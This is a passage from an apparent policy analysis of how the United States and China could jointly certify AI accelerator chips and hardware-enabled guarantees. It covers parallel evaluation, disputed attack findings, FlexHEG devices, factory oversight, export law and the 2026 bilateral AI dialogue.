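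The evaluations would cost little compared with the chips. If each laboratory assigned 20 people for a year at $300,000 each, the two evaluations would cost $12 million, or 0.4 per cent of the price of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. Time is a tighter constraint than money, because vendors replace their accelerators every year or two.

The vendor would object most strongly to step 2, which puts its design files in a laboratory in the rival state. Using an open root of trust such as Caliptra would reduce how much confidential design information it has to reveal.

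### A disputed finding

Suppose the joint profile requires every successful attack to score at least 25 points. The American laboratory extracts the key from an accelerator chip in two months with specialised commercial tools and scores the attack at 22, so the chip fails. The Chinese laboratory needs five months and a purpose-built machine to extract the key, so it scores its attack at 33 and passes the chip.

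If the American attack works, the lower score should stand, because the existence of a slow attack does not make a fast one any harder. But if the Americans showed how they did it, they would teach the host state to steal keys. They can prove that they have an attack without describing it:

1. Chinese officials pick ten fresh chips, have each one generate a new key pair and record the public keys.
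2. The American team takes the chips away for two months and then returns them.
3. The Chinese officials send the Americans ten random numbers, one for each chip.
4. The Americans sign the numbers without the chips, and the officials check the signatures against the public keys.

Valid signatures show that the Americans have the keys. The Chinese officials learn that an attack exists and roughly how long it takes, but not how it works, how many people the Americans used or what their equipment cost. The two states might therefore do better to set the threshold in months than in points. The Americans could cheat by persuading the vendor to build in a way to read the keys, but a chip with such a backdoor should fail anyway.

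A Chinese claim to have found a hidden function needs a different procedure. If the laboratory can trigger the function, it should do so on a fresh chip in front of American officials. If it has only found code or circuits that it cannot explain, the vendor should have to justify or remove them. Without this rule, a state could block any chip by calling its root of trust suspicious.

Because the two laboratories have opposite motives, each state can give most weight to its own laboratory on the threat it fears. China gains if nobody notices a cheap way to steal keys, so a clean result from its laboratory is weak evidence that none exists, but the American laboratory has a strong reason to look for one. The Chinese laboratory has the stronger motive to look for hidden functions.

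None of these procedures can force a government to sign a certificate. During a dispute, installed chips might keep running for six months while inspectors visit more often. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, such as national intelligence, interviews with staff and sensors that measure a data centre's power use. A state that uses several of these layers could do without the chips' signed replies for a few months.

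### A bilateral arrangement outside the CCRA

The CCRA's preamble leaves room for separate agreements, and the European SOG-IS agreement already goes further than the CCRA. The United States could therefore sign an arrangement with China without leaving the CCRA, and China would not have to join it. Each state would accept the other's certificates for one narrow class of product:

1. The two states name the product type, the profile and the exact editions of the standards.
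2. Each watches the other's certification body handle a real product, as CCRA members do before they admit a new issuer.
3. For every later product, one state's laboratory does the evaluation while observers from the other state attend and read the full report.
4. The relying state accepts the certificate unless it raises an objection within a fixed time.

Avoiding a second evaluation would halve the laboratory bill, but that saving matters less for AI chips than for ordinary products. CCRA members use recognition to avoid repeating work on thousands of products. A treaty might cover only a dozen accelerator models. At $6 million per evaluation, the saving would be $72 million, and a false certificate could cost much more than that.

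As with shadow certification, the weakness is that observers can catch a careless laboratory more easily than a dishonest one. The relying state could repeat some evaluations without warning to deter dishonesty. If it repeated one in four, a false certificate would have a 75 per cent chance of escaping detection, and three would have a 42 per cent chance of all escaping. With only a dozen models, the relying state might as well repeat every evaluation, which amounts to parallel certification.

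The two states would need a bilateral agreement in any case, because parallel certification requires rules on deadlines, disputes, export licences and withdrawal. The CCRA is a poor model for this agreement because it has no legal force.

### Evaluation in a third country

A laboratory in a country that both sides tolerate could evaluate the chip and send both governments the full report. The country would need experienced evaluators and enough independence to let the laboratory report findings that either government dislikes.

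Few countries qualify. In November 2026, nine states joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The signatories include Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore and Qatar, which are six of the CCRA's 18 certificate issuers. Another eleven, including the United States, belong to NATO. That leaves Malaysia, whose laboratories have mostly evaluated software and network products and would need years to learn to attack advanced chips. Switzerland is outside both groups but does not issue CCRA certificates.

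Commercial auditors are another possibility. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider checks that the US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited third-party auditors could carry out within about a year, and suggest that these could also help monitor future international agreements. The checks cover where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. An auditor could use them to keep the register of chips accurate, but not to find out whether a chip's key is safe.

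Putting a facility in a neutral country does not ensure that both sides can trust its equipment. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of building a mutually trusted data centre in such a country, but point out that the two sides would still need confidence that none of the many companies in the chip supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a weakness into the data centre's machines. A laboratory's computers and microscopes would raise the same worry on a smaller scale.

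The third country's government could also give in to pressure, and both rivals' spies would have strong reason to target a laboratory that held the design files. Each rival could reduce its dependence on one host by choosing its own third country, with a Dutch laboratory working alongside a Malaysian one, for example. Each could also send its own evaluators to the neutral laboratory, which would make it almost a joint laboratory.

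### A joint laboratory

In a joint laboratory, staff from both states would work on the same chips in the same rooms. Britain's Huawei centre and the joint work on warhead detectors provide much of the procedure:

1. Each state appoints half the staff, and the other may reject individuals after vetting.
2. Both sides choose the equipment at random from a larger stock and take some of it apart.
3. Design files stay on computers with no outside connection, in a room that neither side can enter alone.
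4. Staff from both states sign each report, and dissenters add their own findings.

This is the most expensive arrangement, because the two states would have to equip and guard a building as well as pay evaluators. It also has the same problem as the shared list of attacks under SOG-IS, since each side would be teaching the other how to steal keys. Both would be tempted to withhold their best attacks, and the joint report would then show only how well the chip withstood weaker ones.

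The joint laboratory would work better if it did no attack research. Its staff could compare photographs of delivered chips with the design, build firmware from source and record each chip's public key. These tasks reveal little about either state's attack methods, and both sides gain from watching them. Each state would continue to run attacks in its own national laboratories under parallel certification.

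### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

All four arrangements assume that a vendor has already designed the chip, probably without a rival state in mind. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding security hardware, called *FlexHEG*, that both sides could trust from the start. They wrote their report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

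A FlexHEG device encloses an AI chip and a second, smaller processor in a case that detects tampering. All data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this *guarantee processor*, which can check what the chip is doing and sign statements about it. It could, for example, confirm that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. If somebody tries to open the case, the device erases its keys. It can also be set to destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers would keep the tamper detector separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set off the detector remotely.

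The companion report, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considers how rival states might come to trust the design:

- *Adapting an existing design* would be the quickest. But vendors build commercial security modules against weaker attackers than states and rush them to market. Open-source projects such as Caliptra avoid some of these problems. A very suspicious state might still fear a subtle weakness from the design stage, and Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC_DRBG as a possible precedent.
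- *Designing a new one together* would require engineers to justify each choice to the other side. A choice that somebody made for a hidden reason would be harder to defend against the alternatives.
- *Duplicating the parts* would let each bloc supply its own guarantee processor to a common specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device could lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra cost could be tolerable, with security rising from perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the device.

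Different parts of a device will probably need different treatment. Engineers can check finished software and processor logic, partly by mathematical proof, so existing designs may be good enough. The science of physical protection is less mature, so rivals may have to design the case together.

The locking rule in the duplicated design would worry a host because either bloc could build a processor that gave a wrong answer on command, and the mismatch would shut down the other bloc's chips. A safer rule would block the signature after a mismatch but leave the chip running, as the joint profile does when a chip detects tampering.

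Another suggestion is that American engineers design the case for chips used in China and Chinese engineers design the case for chips used in America, so that each case comes from the side that wants it to hold. Aarne and Petrie advise against doing the same for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing function could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### Watching the factory

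A trusted design is little use if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body, the member states or both oversee production. Their measures include:

- locking manufacturing machines, where feasible, so that they make only the approved design unless an international representative authorises a change;
- posting a representative of each major bloc at the factory, with cameras and background checks on staff;
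- sending guarantee processors to randomly chosen testing sites, which the manufacturer does not run;
- distributing finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody can arrange to buy an altered batch;
- testing about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly, and letting outside researchers obtain random samples.

At that sampling rate, if 1,000 devices have been altered, there is a 63 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of them. The chance exceeds 99 per cent with 5,000 altered devices and is below 10 per cent with 100. The chance of detecting an alteration could be lower, because inspectors might photograph the circuits of only some of the sampled devices, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. If they photographed one in ten, the chance of detecting an alteration visible only in photographs would be below 10 per cent with 1,000 altered devices.

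Aarne and Petrie answer that an attacker would have to defeat the overseers in the factory, the random routing, the testing site and the final sample all at once. This is a good reply for alterations made at the factory, but not for functions that the designers built in.

Politics would complicate the oversight as well. Most leading AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Having Chinese inspectors in those factories would be delicate for all three governments, so the two states might prefer to have the guarantee processor made elsewhere on older equipment.

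### The limits of FlexHEG

Petrie and colleagues expect commercial demand for secure AI models and American export controls to pay for early versions. They cite a US framework from January 2025 that set security conditions for some overseas data centres, but Washington announced four months later that it would rescind it. The Chip Security Act might create similar demand, but a device that began as an American export control would have the same reputation in China as the H20. Petrie and colleagues would respond by sharing the documents, explaining each design decision to foreign experts and letting them take sampled parts apart. They describe the result as a temporary solution until the states can agree on a new design.

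They also accept several limits. Strong physical security and reliable checking methods could take several years to develop, and early versions may have to compromise on both. The devices could govern only large-scale computing, because determined groups will always find some unprotected chips. A device cannot detect what people do with its output. If an AI model searches a program for weaknesses, the computation looks the same whether the owner plans to repair or exploit them.

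No existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips, according to Petrie and colleagues. Two laboratories could hardly evaluate the protective case in parallel until someone had specified what it must withstand.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips and random inspections of data centres to stop owners from gathering unprotected chips into large clusters.

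Firmware updates bring back the dispute over kill switches. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it receives new firmware regularly, for example every three months. Under their version for international rules, several states would have to sign each change. A state that withheld its signature could then stop its rival's chips within three months. Aarne and Petrie's appendix on updates considers letting firmware last longer when states disagree and keeping a baseline set of rules as a fallback. A location check alone doesn't need the expiry rule, because the verifying side can stop accepting replies from old firmware.

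### Export rules, trade secrets and flaws

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, treats verification as a technical question but warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a scheme before technical limits do. It does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

The American licence rules that would hinder a Chinese S.A.F.E. reviewer would also hinder a Chinese laboratory, and often a Chinese evaluator in a third country. China's Export Control Law of 2020 similarly restricts Chinese citizens and companies from giving foreigners technical documents about controlled goods. The treaty would therefore need an exemption in both countries' laws for named evaluators, named products and the files that the profile requires. The US Commerce Department set a small precedent for treating evaluation separately in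 May 2025, when it warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips could break American rules but made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to analyse it, including by destroying it.

Testing an accelerator over a network connection could also cause problems, because Chinese evaluators might fall under US rules on remote access unless the exemption covered them. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued new rules on 16 November 2026 restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

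Vendors may have less reason to cooperate than Huawei had in Britain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese orders for it were scarce. If Nvidia expects few sales in China, it gains little by opening its designs to Chinese laboratories. The two governments could make evaluation a condition of selling chips anywhere the treaty applied, or pay vendors to use an open root of trust. They could also bar evaluators from working for a vendor's competitors for several years. That would reassure vendors about careless staff, but not about staff who work for an intelligence service.

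Laboratories in both countries answer to their own governments. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and American authorities can order companies to hand over information and keep the order secret. Parallel certification protects a state from a false pass by the rival's laboratory, because the state does not rely on that laboratory, but it does not stop the laboratory from giving design files or newly found flaws to its government.

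Whoever finds a flaw first can report it or exploit it. China's reporting rules bring flaws to its government early, and the United States has an official process for deciding whether its agencies disclose a flaw or keep it secret. An agency that hides a flaw in a shared root of trust, such as Caliptra, leaves its own country's chips exposed. If each country runs only its own chips, hiding a flaw in the other's design does not expose its own. China's move towards domestic chips therefore weakens one of the main incentives to report flaws, and a root of trust that both countries' vendors adopted would restore it.

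The treaty could also require tests of the laboratories' honesty. Before an evaluation, a small joint team could plant a few serious weaknesses in the sample firmware without telling the evaluators. A laboratory that failed to report most of them would be careless or secretive, giving the other state reason to discount its work. A clever laboratory might still recognise the planted flaws, report them all and keep the real ones secret.

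### The US–China AI dialogue

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue, and the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

Officials have not publicly mentioned chip certification as a topic for the talks. Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in a speech on 10 November he added an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before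 release. That exchange is the closest topic to certification, but it concerns models, not hardware.

Most mentions of verification have noted its absence. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

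VOA reported that even the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He also thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Joint certification would need the same arrangements and would expose far more sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

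Researchers outside government have gone further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, discusses three complementary approaches to checking commitments, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. It cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, recommends limited sharing of testing methods through the official dialogue, with unofficial meetings for less sensitive subjects.

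Unofficial meetings would suit a first trial of parallel certification. One laboratory from each country could evaluate the same version of Caliptra against a short shared profile, then exchange findings using the hash procedure. Because the code is public, the trial should not need an export licence. Neither government would have to accept the result. Organisers would need to agree beforehand when to tell the Caliptra project about any flaw, since both Chinese and American companies could be using the design. Trump and Xi would not have to approve the trial at their next planned meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.
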